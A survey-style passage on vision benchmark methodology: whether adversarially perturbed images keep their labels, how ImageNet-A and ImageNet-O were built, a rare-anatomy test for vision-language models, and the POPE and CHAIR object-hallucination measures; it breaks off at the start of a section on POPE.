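The figure of 727 is a rough estimate from a small, in-house panel. The three people knew the images were perturbed, and the web page they used kept a running score. Someone who knows that an attacker has altered a dog-like picture may guess it used to be something else. The rule for validity was also lenient, because one confident person could outvote three judges who saw another class. Both the panel's knowledge and the lenient rule would make the count of invalid images too low.

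Other features of the study raise the count. Judging by their scores, the people mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so some of the 727 images were probably unclear before anyone attacked them. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so about 630 of its 2,629 failures would have happened without an attack.

The 96.46% estimate of human accuracy is partly circular. Because the panel removed images that most of its members had got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining images was bound to rise. A fairer estimate would use one group to remove images and another to measure accuracy.

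The group put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more judgements. Later studies with human judges have mostly used other kinds of images, and their results suggest that the share of invalid images depends heavily on the attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes that had been attacked with geometric masks. They were more than 93% accurate at every difficulty level, while several models did much worse even at the easy level. That study was small too, with 25 images per level, but it gives no sign that the masks made many labels wrong.

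Researchers still score CIFAR-10 networks on changed images using the original images' labels, as Salvatore and colleagues did in March 2026. A weak attack makes the score too high. Changed images that no longer fit their labels make it too low, because the network is marked wrong for not predicting a label that no longer applies.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A tester who checks only the recorded failures will miss images whose correct label changed while the model's output stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues produced such images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one case, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and networks trained to ignore small changes still classified it as a 3.

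For each digit, their automatic method searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used the difference between the two to alter the original within a norm bound. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The group accepted a new label for a digit if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on that label. All the judges gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the results for the altered ones.

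| Largest change to a pixel (scale 0 to 1) | New label, automatic method | New label, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The group used these digits to test a certified defence, a network with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the bound will change its answer. The proof guaranteed 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a bound of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer will stay the same even when the alteration has turned the digit into a different one.

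Defended networks did worse on this test than an undefended one. At 0.4, the undefended network gave the new label for 51% of the digits that had changed class, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks. Some of those defences were not designed for changes of this kind or size, so the comparison between them is not fair. But in a separate experiment, the group trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations, and those trained against larger ones missed more of the real changes.

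Using one bound for every kind of change creates a conflict. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size ε\*. A network that keeps its answer under all changes up to a bound larger than ε\* will call that 5 a 3. If the network is stable only up to ε\*, an attacker may still fool it with a somewhat larger change that leaves the digit a 3. A different measure of distance could avoid the conflict, but it would have to place every picture of a 3 closer to the original than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

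A bound of 0.4 equals 102/255, far more than CIFAR-10 tests allow, and MNIST digits are unusually simple. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that smaller changes can also matter in photographs. In one example, a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations extends to these changes.

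### Perturbations that affect people

Many perturbations that fool a model look like faint noise to a person, but others make a person see a different animal. What a person sees depends largely on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took ten ordinary networks, added a layer to each that imitated the blurring of the human eye, and attacked all ten at once with a large bound of 32/255. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

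A drop in accuracy might only show that the perturbation had made the picture harder to see. As a control, the researchers also showed pictures with the perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation had almost the same statistics but hardly affected the models. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls.

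In another condition, neither choice was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they picked the class the attacker had aimed for, so the perturbation had pushed them towards a particular answer as well as making the picture less clear.

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their changes to the images had fooled participants or changed the true class. They concluded that the changes had fooled participants, since people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. Test builders should therefore not rush annotators, because a hurried wrong answer could make a valid image look invalid. If careful, unhurried annotators see another class, the old label is no longer usable, even if the researcher knows what the original image showed.

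In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With an L2 bound of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

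An L2 norm of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but larger than most robustness tests allow. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, alters every value by about 20/255, while a limit of 8/255 per value permits an L2 norm of at most about 12. The viewing time was also short, although the effect was much the same between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

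The contrast fits the idea that ordinary networks rely on faint patterns that people do not notice. An adversarially trained network relies less on them, so the attacker has to change edges, textures and shapes that people also use. Labels inherited from the original images are therefore more likely to be wrong when researchers attack the most robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues tested one of these, their record network, and found that 28% of the images it failed on were invalid. That figure may not apply to less robust networks.

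Robust networks and people still disagree about many pictures, so a tester cannot simply use a robust network's answer as the new label. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For each picture, ten people chose between the two classifiers' answers.

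Each of the four classifiers matched individual participants' answers about half the time on the pictures made with it. The two classifiers used to make each picture always chose opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person and their average had to be 50%. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

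### Noticing a change is a separate question

Researchers often ask people whether a picture looks altered instead of asking what it shows. The answers matter to an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but they do not establish whether the label is right, because a photograph of a panda can be visibly noisy and still show a panda.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to spot perturbations in bird photographs. People did poorly at 1/255, but noticed more than half of the perturbations at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The task probably made detection easier than in ordinary life, since participants first saw examples of perturbed pictures and then judged each photograph in several versions. Even so, the results cast doubt on the common description of 8/255 as invisible. They don't show whether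 the changed images still deserved their labels, which were names of 200 bird species that most people could not have checked.

The question of noticing is especially important for unrestricted adversarial examples, whose makers often claim that their changes look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, developed a procedure for testing that claim. They start from an image with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered version then qualifies as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

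1. The label that people most often give the altered image is the same as for the original.
2. The model gives the altered image a different label.
3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a set tolerance of their rating for unaltered images.

Each image must have only one correct label, so that an attacker can't claim success by moving the model from one right answer to another. The group therefore selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs by hand, using earlier annotations to exclude pictures with more than one ImageNet object.

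Participants were recruited online and screened before the main task. They had to read five colour-blindness test images without a mistake, then pick the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task contained 50 unaltered photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks were heavily damaged pictures that nobody should have called real, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who failed two checks was excluded.

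The group invited 128 participants for the first attack, and screening removed 38 of them. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test and 5 failed the attention checks. Another 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74. All those invited had previously reported normal colour vision, and the group suspected that some of those who failed the colour test were not paying attention.

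Across six attacks, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no real difference. If the data would not be surprising, the result is "not significant", which can mean that the difference is small or that the study is too small to measure it.

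Suppose a handful of people rate altered images 0.5 points lower than real ones, with a confidence interval from 1.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gap of 1.5 points, which would be obvious to most viewers. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the images look alike, and asking fewer people makes such a result more likely even when the images look different.

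An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the images look alike. Researchers first decide what difference is too small to matter. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied across random subsets of participants. They then ran two tests, one to rule out that real images scored more than 0.2 points higher and one to rule out that altered images did. An attack passes only if both tests are significant. The calculation also accounted for different people rating different images.

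None of the six attacks passed. The table shows the average ratings and the share of altered images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, recognised as altered.

| Attack | Real images | Altered images | Difference | Caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 89% |
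| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61% |

The first three attacks change colours, and the others use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The differences are more than five times the tolerance, which clearly shows that people can see the changes. Failing the equivalence test would not be enough to show this, because a very small study would fail it too. People noticed AdvPP's changes least, but it fooled the target network on only 8% of the photographs. Natural Color Fool succeeded on 92% and looked the most altered.

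All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which probably required larger changes to the images than an ordinary network would have. The results therefore do not show that the original papers were wrong about their own images.

### What the ratings cost and what they leave open

A 50-participant study of one attack cost about £215, or about 4p for each of the 5,000 ratings. This includes payments to people who failed the checks. GPT-4o could rate one altered version of each of the 2,966 photographs for about $4.90, or less than a fifth of a cent per image.

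GPT-4o's cheaper ratings exposed the most obvious attacks, and it accepted 96% of the real photographs as real. But it caught only 29% of the AdvPP images, giving them an average rating of +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people. A researcher relying on GPT-4o would have concluded that these images mostly looked real. Newer models may do better, but a tester would still need some human ratings to check them on a new attack. Standard image-quality formulas could not replace human ratings either. Taken together, they ranked Natural Color Fool best, although people rated its images as the most clearly altered.

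Fazlija and colleagues measured only whether images looked altered, so their ratings bear on the third condition of their definition but not on the first. Natural Color Fool, for example, coloured a photograph labelled "green lizard" a strong, unnatural red. The raters could see that such pictures looked wrong, but nobody asked them whether "green lizard" was still the right label. The ACA attack generated pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object in an abstract form. A more polished picture of that kind might pass as a real photograph and still not show the object named in its label.

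### Labelling both versions without the expected answer

To find out whether a label still holds, a tester can have people label the original and the altered image separately, without showing them the expected answer. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of attacked images. Include some that the model classified correctly, because they may have changed class too.
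2. Mix the altered images with their originals and give the two versions of each picture to different people. Do not reveal the reference label, the model's answer or which images are altered.
3. Ask what the picture shows, with no time limit. Offer the possible classes in random order, along with "more than one of these" and "none of these or can't tell".
4. Include a few easy pictures to catch inattentive people, and repeat some pictures to see whether each person answers consistently.
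5. Collect several answers per image and apply a rule chosen in advance, such as the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required.

People cannot read a whole list of 1,000 classes, so the tester can offer a short list containing the reference label, the model's answer and several other plausible classes. If the tester offered only the first two, people would have to choose one of them even if the picture showed neither.

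The two sets of answers then show where a problem arose:

| People's answer for the original | People's answer for the altered image | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Reference label | Keep the image and score the model as usual |
| Reference label | Another class | Remove the image, or score it against the new class |
| Reference label | No agreement | Remove the image |
| Another class, several classes or no agreement | Any answer | Correct or remove the original before testing |

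A sample is usually enough to tell whether invalid images matter. If 28% of a random sample of 300 failures are invalid, the share among all the failures is probably within about five percentage points of that. The tester can then report robust accuracy both with and without the estimated share of invalid images. An attack on another network will produce different perturbations, so the tester has to repeat the check for each network.

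## Collecting unaltered photographs that models misclassify

Test builders can also look for unaltered photographs that a model already misclassifies. They usually do this by adversarial filtering, running a chosen model on a large pool of images and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. This automates most of the search, but people then have to check what each remaining photograph shows.

### Building ImageNet-A

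Hendrycks and colleagues brought adversarial filtering to image collections in 2019 with ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs. They used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion among them would be a serious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. This excluded more forgivable errors, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that were rare, had changed a lot since 2012 (such as "iPod"), often formed the backdrop of a picture (such as "valley") or tended to overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb").

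The photographs came from sites including iNaturalist, where users upload and identify animals and plants, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' own labels and tags served as provisional labels. The group then narrowed down the pool as follows:

1. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. One network had extra training on the 200 classes. The other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that could answer only with those 200.
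2. They deleted the photograph if a network classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion, because a few confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common.
4. They picked clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

The numbers for dragonflies show how much each stage removed.

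| Stage | Dragonfly photographs | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Shortlisted after the cap on confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Selected by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one photograph in a thousand reached the final set. With at most 15 photographs per wrong answer, the shortlist must have covered at least 97 different wrong answers, so the networks did not just mistake dragonflies for one or two similar insects. Time limited the last stage, and the group wrote that they could have selected hundreds more photographs.

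ImageNet's validation images would have supplied too few such photographs. In 2026 Guo applied a similar ten-crop rule, with one ResNet-50, to the 10,000 validation images of the same 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed, or roughly one per class. When Guo let the network answer with any of the 1,000 classes, 6.9% passed. Limiting the answers to 200 classes therefore removed most of the network's mistakes and left confusions between very different things.

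### Why graduate students chose the pictures

The filter also keeps photographs with wrong tags, so someone who knows all the classes has to check each photograph. An annotator asked only whether a photograph shows a dragonfly may correctly say yes but overlook the mushroom beside it, which is also one of the 200 classes and so an equally correct label.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected the usual annotation methods to miss many such pictures, so they had graduate students memorise the classes and build ImageNet-A over several months. They estimated the students' accuracy on the set at about 90%. This suggests that people can classify most of the photographs, although people who haven't memorised the classes would probably do worse. Later estimates put the share of wrong labels at about 6% to 10%.

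### What the failures had in common

Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated objects with their usual surroundings and applied some concepts too broadly, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and digital clocks as keyboards or calculators. The classifiers also relied heavily on colour and texture, as in several of the dragonfly pictures.

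Networks other than the two used as filters also misclassified most of the photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of them right, DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got 2.16%, and the older AlexNet got 1.77%. Guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. Larger and newer designs did better, and the best, DeiT-base, got 28.2%. DeiT-base is a vision transformer, which doesn't use the convolutions that the other networks are built on.

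Common remedies helped little. The group tried data augmentation methods, which alter or mix the training pictures, and the best one raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised it to 11.4%. The group also trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, and it still scored below 2%. If one simple feature shared by the photographs had caused the errors, the network would probably have learned to handle it from this training.

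### ImageNet-O and objects outside the list

A classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them even when the object is not on the list. Ideally, its confidence would then be low. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, to test this. They took ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k, and removed every image belonging to ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images, kept those it assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One example is a picture of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the ImageNet class "triceratops" but does not belong to it.

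The test mixes these images with 10,000 ordinary validation images from 200 classes and ranks them all by the model's confidence, lowest first. A good model ranks the unfamiliar objects first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about 16.7% for a random one, because a sixth of the images are unfamiliar. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% and DeiT-base scored 24.8%.

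These scores depend on the unfamiliar images containing nothing from the list. Guo cites a 2023 inspection that found objects from the known classes in 20% of ImageNet-O's images. A confident answer may be correct for some of those images.

### Is the object hard to recognise, or the scene?

Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for patterns by eye. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested one explanation more directly in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They argued that the backgrounds in ImageNet-A are larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ImageNet. Red foxes often fill only a small part of the picture, and some stingrays lie on a shore. The students had excluded pictures that showed objects from two of the 200 classes, but some of the remaining pictures still contained distracting objects from outside those classes.

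The group first used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer, on 100 random photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. Such maps are only suggestive, so the group also removed the backgrounds. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the group kept only what was inside. The group dropped 127 photographs that showed objects of several classes or that the volunteers could not recognise even when they knew the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance.

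| Network | Whole photographs | Cropped photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses perturbed images as additional training examples. Cropping helped all four networks, but it also enlarged the object, because the networks scale every input to a fixed size. To separate the two effects, the group ran ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object close to its original size. Accuracy was 16.9%, which suggests that about two-thirds of ResNet-50's gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object.

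ResNet-50 scored exactly zero because the builders had removed every photograph it classified correctly, so almost any change to the input would turn a few failures into successes. But a newly trained ResNet-50 scores only about 2% on the whole photographs, so this effect probably accounts for little of the gain.

Guo replayed the filter and found independent evidence that it favours small objects. Among the validation images that passed the filter with a correct label, the labelled object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of those classes.

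Whether this is a fault in ImageNet-A depends on the kind of system being tested. Li and colleagues pointed out that many vision systems first locate an object and then classify it, so the classifier receives little background. Someone testing such a system wants to know how the classifier handles unusual poses, unusual lighting or partly hidden objects. But a system that labels whole photographs has to identify a small fox in a large landscape, so ImageNet-A's backgrounds are a legitimate part of its test.

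### ImageNet-A-Plus and its human test

For the first purpose, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus from the same photographs. They removed pictures in which the object's share of the image was less than an eighth of the ImageNet average for its class, and pictures whose crop ResNet-50 could recognise. They trimmed the rest until the object filled about as much of the picture as is normal for its class, such as 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. This left 3,286 images.

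ResNet-50 again scored zero by design. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.6% right, compared with 35.5% on the untrimmed versions of the same photographs. Background had therefore caused some of its mistakes, but it still misclassified about half the pictures with most of the background removed.

The group recruited four people aged 20 to 24 to measure human accuracy. It trained them on three pictures from each of the 200 classes, then tested them on 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two scored below the required 90% and did not continue. The other two classified 600 random images from ImageNet-A-Plus and could look at the training pictures at any time.

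One person got 79.5% right and the other 76.7%, well ahead of the best network tested. Both were right on 384 images, exactly one on 169, and neither on 47, so at least one person recognised 92% of the images. The remaining 8% are doubtful as adversarial examples, since neither person could classify them. The networks also did worst on the images that people found hardest, which suggests that some of their failures occur because the picture is difficult for anyone.

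Two people are too few to measure human accuracy precisely, especially when they had passed a screening test that half the candidates failed. But they had trained for the task and still missed more than a fifth of the images, so a dataset builder's estimate of human accuracy needs a separate check.

### Scores on ImageNet-A today

Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen from about 2% to over 90%. Much of the early progress came from larger networks and more training images. Li and colleagues mention a 2020 network that reached 83.7% using a very large collection of extra images. *DINOv2* (2023) gives 23.9% for DINO, a network trained on ImageNet-1k without labels, and 63.8% for a version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned web images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) compares three sizes of the DINOv2 network, all based on the same collection of 142 million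 images. The small network scored 34.1%, the medium 55.5% and the large 71.4%.

By August 2025 the leading networks on ImageNet-A included SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learn from images paired with text. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that both outperformed the strongest network trained on labelled images, and that the DINOv3 model, which learns from images alone, was close behind Perception Encoder. In November 2026 Guo tested 103 public classifiers on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A photographs, and the best got 91.5% right.

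That is about as high as the estimate for the graduate students. More than nine in ten of the photographs are no longer adversarial examples for this classifier. Some of its remaining mistakes are probably correct answers to photographs with wrong labels. With only 600 images, chance alone could also move the score by about two points either way. ImageNet-A can still expose weaknesses in small or older models, but it can now hardly rank the best ones.

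The rise does not prove that current models have overcome the weaknesses that Hendrycks and colleagues described. The photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned that training sets collected from the web may include pictures from the same sources. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the three DINOv2 networks drew on the same image collection and still differed by 37 points. But the photographs were selected because two ResNet-50s misclassified them, and a newer model may have weaknesses that those networks did not.

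The choice of filter also affects comparisons between models. ResNet-50, the filter for ImageNet-A, came last on that set among Guo's 103 classifiers. On ImageNet-Hard, a later set filtered with a CLIP model, that CLIP model came last. A model's low rank on a filtered set is therefore poor evidence of weakness if the builders used that model, or a closely related one, as the filter.

### Rare anatomy as a test for VLMs

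Test builders can also choose images likely to be difficult without running a model. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected medical images of rare anatomy for *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. They suspected that VLMs had learned what bodies normally look like and would give the normal answer even when the image showed something else.

Their benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, contains 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. The images include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and ordinary photographs. Some of the unusual conditions are not very rare. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined at the bottom, and one baby in every 800 to 2,700 is born with an extra finger or toe.

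Clinicians and data scientists wrote 34 questions with short, checkable answers, such as "How many kidneys are visible?" and "Which side of the body is the tip of the heart on?" Each question comes with typical and unusual images, which have different correct answers. A model that always gave the normal answer, whatever the image showed, would do very well on the typical images and fail on all the unusual ones.

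The images came from public medical collections, including Radiopaedia, a site for radiology cases. These sources generally documented the main anatomical finding, so the group did not have to diagnose every patient from scratch. Two team members with medical affiliations proposed the conditions and checked the images' quality. When a scan had many slices, the group consulted a medical student to choose one that was enough to answer the question. The group also removed markings that revealed the answer.

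Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions. Their results show that people without specialist training can see most of the answers. The table gives the students' average and the results of some of the 25 VLMs. The last column is the share of unusual images for which the students or the model gave the answer expected for normal anatomy.

| | Unusual anatomy | Typical anatomy | Normal answer given for unusual anatomy |
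|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 83.0% | 91.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 79.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.8% | 67.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4 | 38.9% | 71.8% | 43.1% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 33.0% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 81.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 89.9% | 71.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 11.1% | 42.9% | 36.0% |

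The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. Most of their errors were answers that would have been correct for normal anatomy. GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the unusual images, and nearly nine out of ten of those errors were of this kind. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models reported two kidneys 96% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on typical anatomy, so it would have ranked first on a test with only typical images, but it had one of the lower scores on unusual anatomy.

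The obvious remedies did not close the gap. In the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) scored 25.0% on unusual anatomy, and the largest (235 billion) scored 25.9%. Mentioning possible rare anatomy in the prompt raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of eight models and lowered it for the eighth. Giving three models more time to reason changed their accuracy on unusual images by at most four points. When the group allowed the answer "Unsure", the models rarely used it.

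Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark is also small, with only a few images for some questions. GPT-5 scored zero on 16 of the 34 conditions, so its average would change considerably with a different mix. The tasks are much simpler than a diagnosis, and Mayer and colleagues do not claim to have measured how the models would perform in a clinic. But reporting two kidneys when there is one is an error that could matter to a surgeon.

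### Gaining realism and losing control

The main advantage of unaltered images is that they show failures that can happen without an attacker, such as misreading a scan of a horseshoe kidney. Resistance to perturbations does not guarantee success on such images, so testers concerned about unusual scenes need pictures of them. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A correctly, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50.

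The main disadvantage of unaltered photographs is that the cause of a failure is harder to identify. When a perturbation changes a model's answer, the tester can compare two images that are identical except for the perturbation. A photograph of a fox in ImageNet-A differs from an ordinary one in background, lighting, pose and the size of the fox all at once, so the tester has to guess which of these differences caused the failure.

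Controlled changes can recover some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues altered the colours of a picture that a classifier had labelled "banana" with high confidence, and the classifier then labelled it correctly. This is good evidence that colour had caused that mistake. Cropping gives similar evidence about backgrounds if the tester also checks the effect of size.

The matched images in AdversarialAnatomyBench are less tightly controlled, because each pair shows two different patients. Mayer and colleagues found that image quality was similar in the typical and unusual images. They also changed the prompt to describe the unusual anatomy as normal, and the models then did worse on the typical images. This supports the idea that expectations influenced the answers, but it does not rule out poor vision as a second cause. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every structure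 it was supposed to count, it drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of the typical images and only 9.9% of the unusual ones.

Unaltered images are also harder to replace than perturbed ones. A tester can run the same attack on each new model to get new perturbed images with provisional labels. Filtering photographs with a newer model is just as easy to automate, but people then have to inspect the photographs that remain, and a stronger model will usually leave fewer usable ones.

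## Finding images in which models report objects that are not there

Testers can look for object hallucinations by asking a VLM about an object that is not in the picture. The reference label is then "no", which takes more work to check than "yes". A checker can confirm that a picture contains a chair by finding one, but has to search the whole picture to confirm that there is none.

### POPE and its three kinds of absent object

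Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which remains a standard test. It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection whose annotators marked the objects of 80 everyday classes in every picture. For each photograph, POPE has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how the builders chose the absent objects:

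- **Random:** any classes not marked in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the classes that are most frequent in the whole dataset but not marked in this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the unmarked classes that most often occur together with the objects in the photograph. A desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse might get a question about a mouse.

Here, "adversarial" refers only to how the questions were chosen. The photographs are unaltered, and the builders did not run a model to select them. *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) renamed this version "Concurrence" to avoid confusion with the perturbed images it also tested. All three versions rely on the annotators having marked every object, but *RePOPE* (2025) found errors in the annotations.

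The popular and adversarial versions came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues had four VLMs describe MSCOCO photographs and counted which absent objects they mentioned. On average, the ten most common MSCOCO classes made up 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in a picture. Much of the models' training data derived from MSCOCO, so the models may have learned which objects to expect.

The table shows accuracy on the three versions and how often each model answered "yes" in the adversarial version, where "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions.

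| Model (2023) | Random | Popular | Adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 98.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

In both the random and the adversarial version, InstructBLIP confirmed about 93% of the objects that were present. It also reported about 16% of the absent objects as present in the random version and 45% in the adversarial one. The absent objects in the random version were apparently easy to reject because they did not fit the scene.

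The last three models said "yes" to almost everything, so their answers contain hardly any information about the pictures. F1, the main score Li and colleagues used, partly hides this. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A program that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MiniGPT-4 did tell some present objects from absent ones, but its F1 in the adversarial version was only 71.4%.

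### Counting hallucinations in captions

An older measure, CHAIR, applies to a model's free-form captions. A program picks out the objects mentioned in a caption and compares them with the image's annotations. The main score is the share of mentioned objects that the annotators did not mark.

Li and colleagues objected that this score depends on the wording of the request. LLaVA's score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", and its captions grew from about 64 to 91 words. LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings. This is limited evidence that POPE is stable, because a model that nearly always says "yes" will score close to 66.7% however the question is worded.

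Matching words to objects also goes wrong. *CLOSE* (2026) shows how often, using captions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 500 images. The standard CHAIR program counted 440 hallucinated mentions. Simple rules removed 127 of them, including 80 in which the caption used "orange" as a colour and the program had counted a fruit. Judges who looked at the images without knowing where the remaining 313 mentions came from sorted them as follows:

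| Judgement | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Object absent, in at least one of two passes | 99 |
| Word used in another sense | 114 |
| Borderline case between categories | 41 |
| Object present in the image | 33 |
| Other disagreement or unclear | 26 |

Both passes found the object absent for only 58 of the original 440 mentions (13%). The model hallucinated in about one image in nine, but the program made the problem look several times as large. These captions are over 300 words long, which gives such a program many chances to misread a word.

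A yes-or-no answer needs no such parsing. Li and colleagues checked whether these answers agreed with what the models wrote unprompted. Of 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 had said were absent, only 5 appeared in its captions, and 961 of the 1,034 objects in its captions had received a "yes". InstructBLIP's answers agreed perfectly with its captions. The two kinds of test therefore seem to measure much the same thing, at least for models that do not always say "yes".

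### What is left of POPE for newer models

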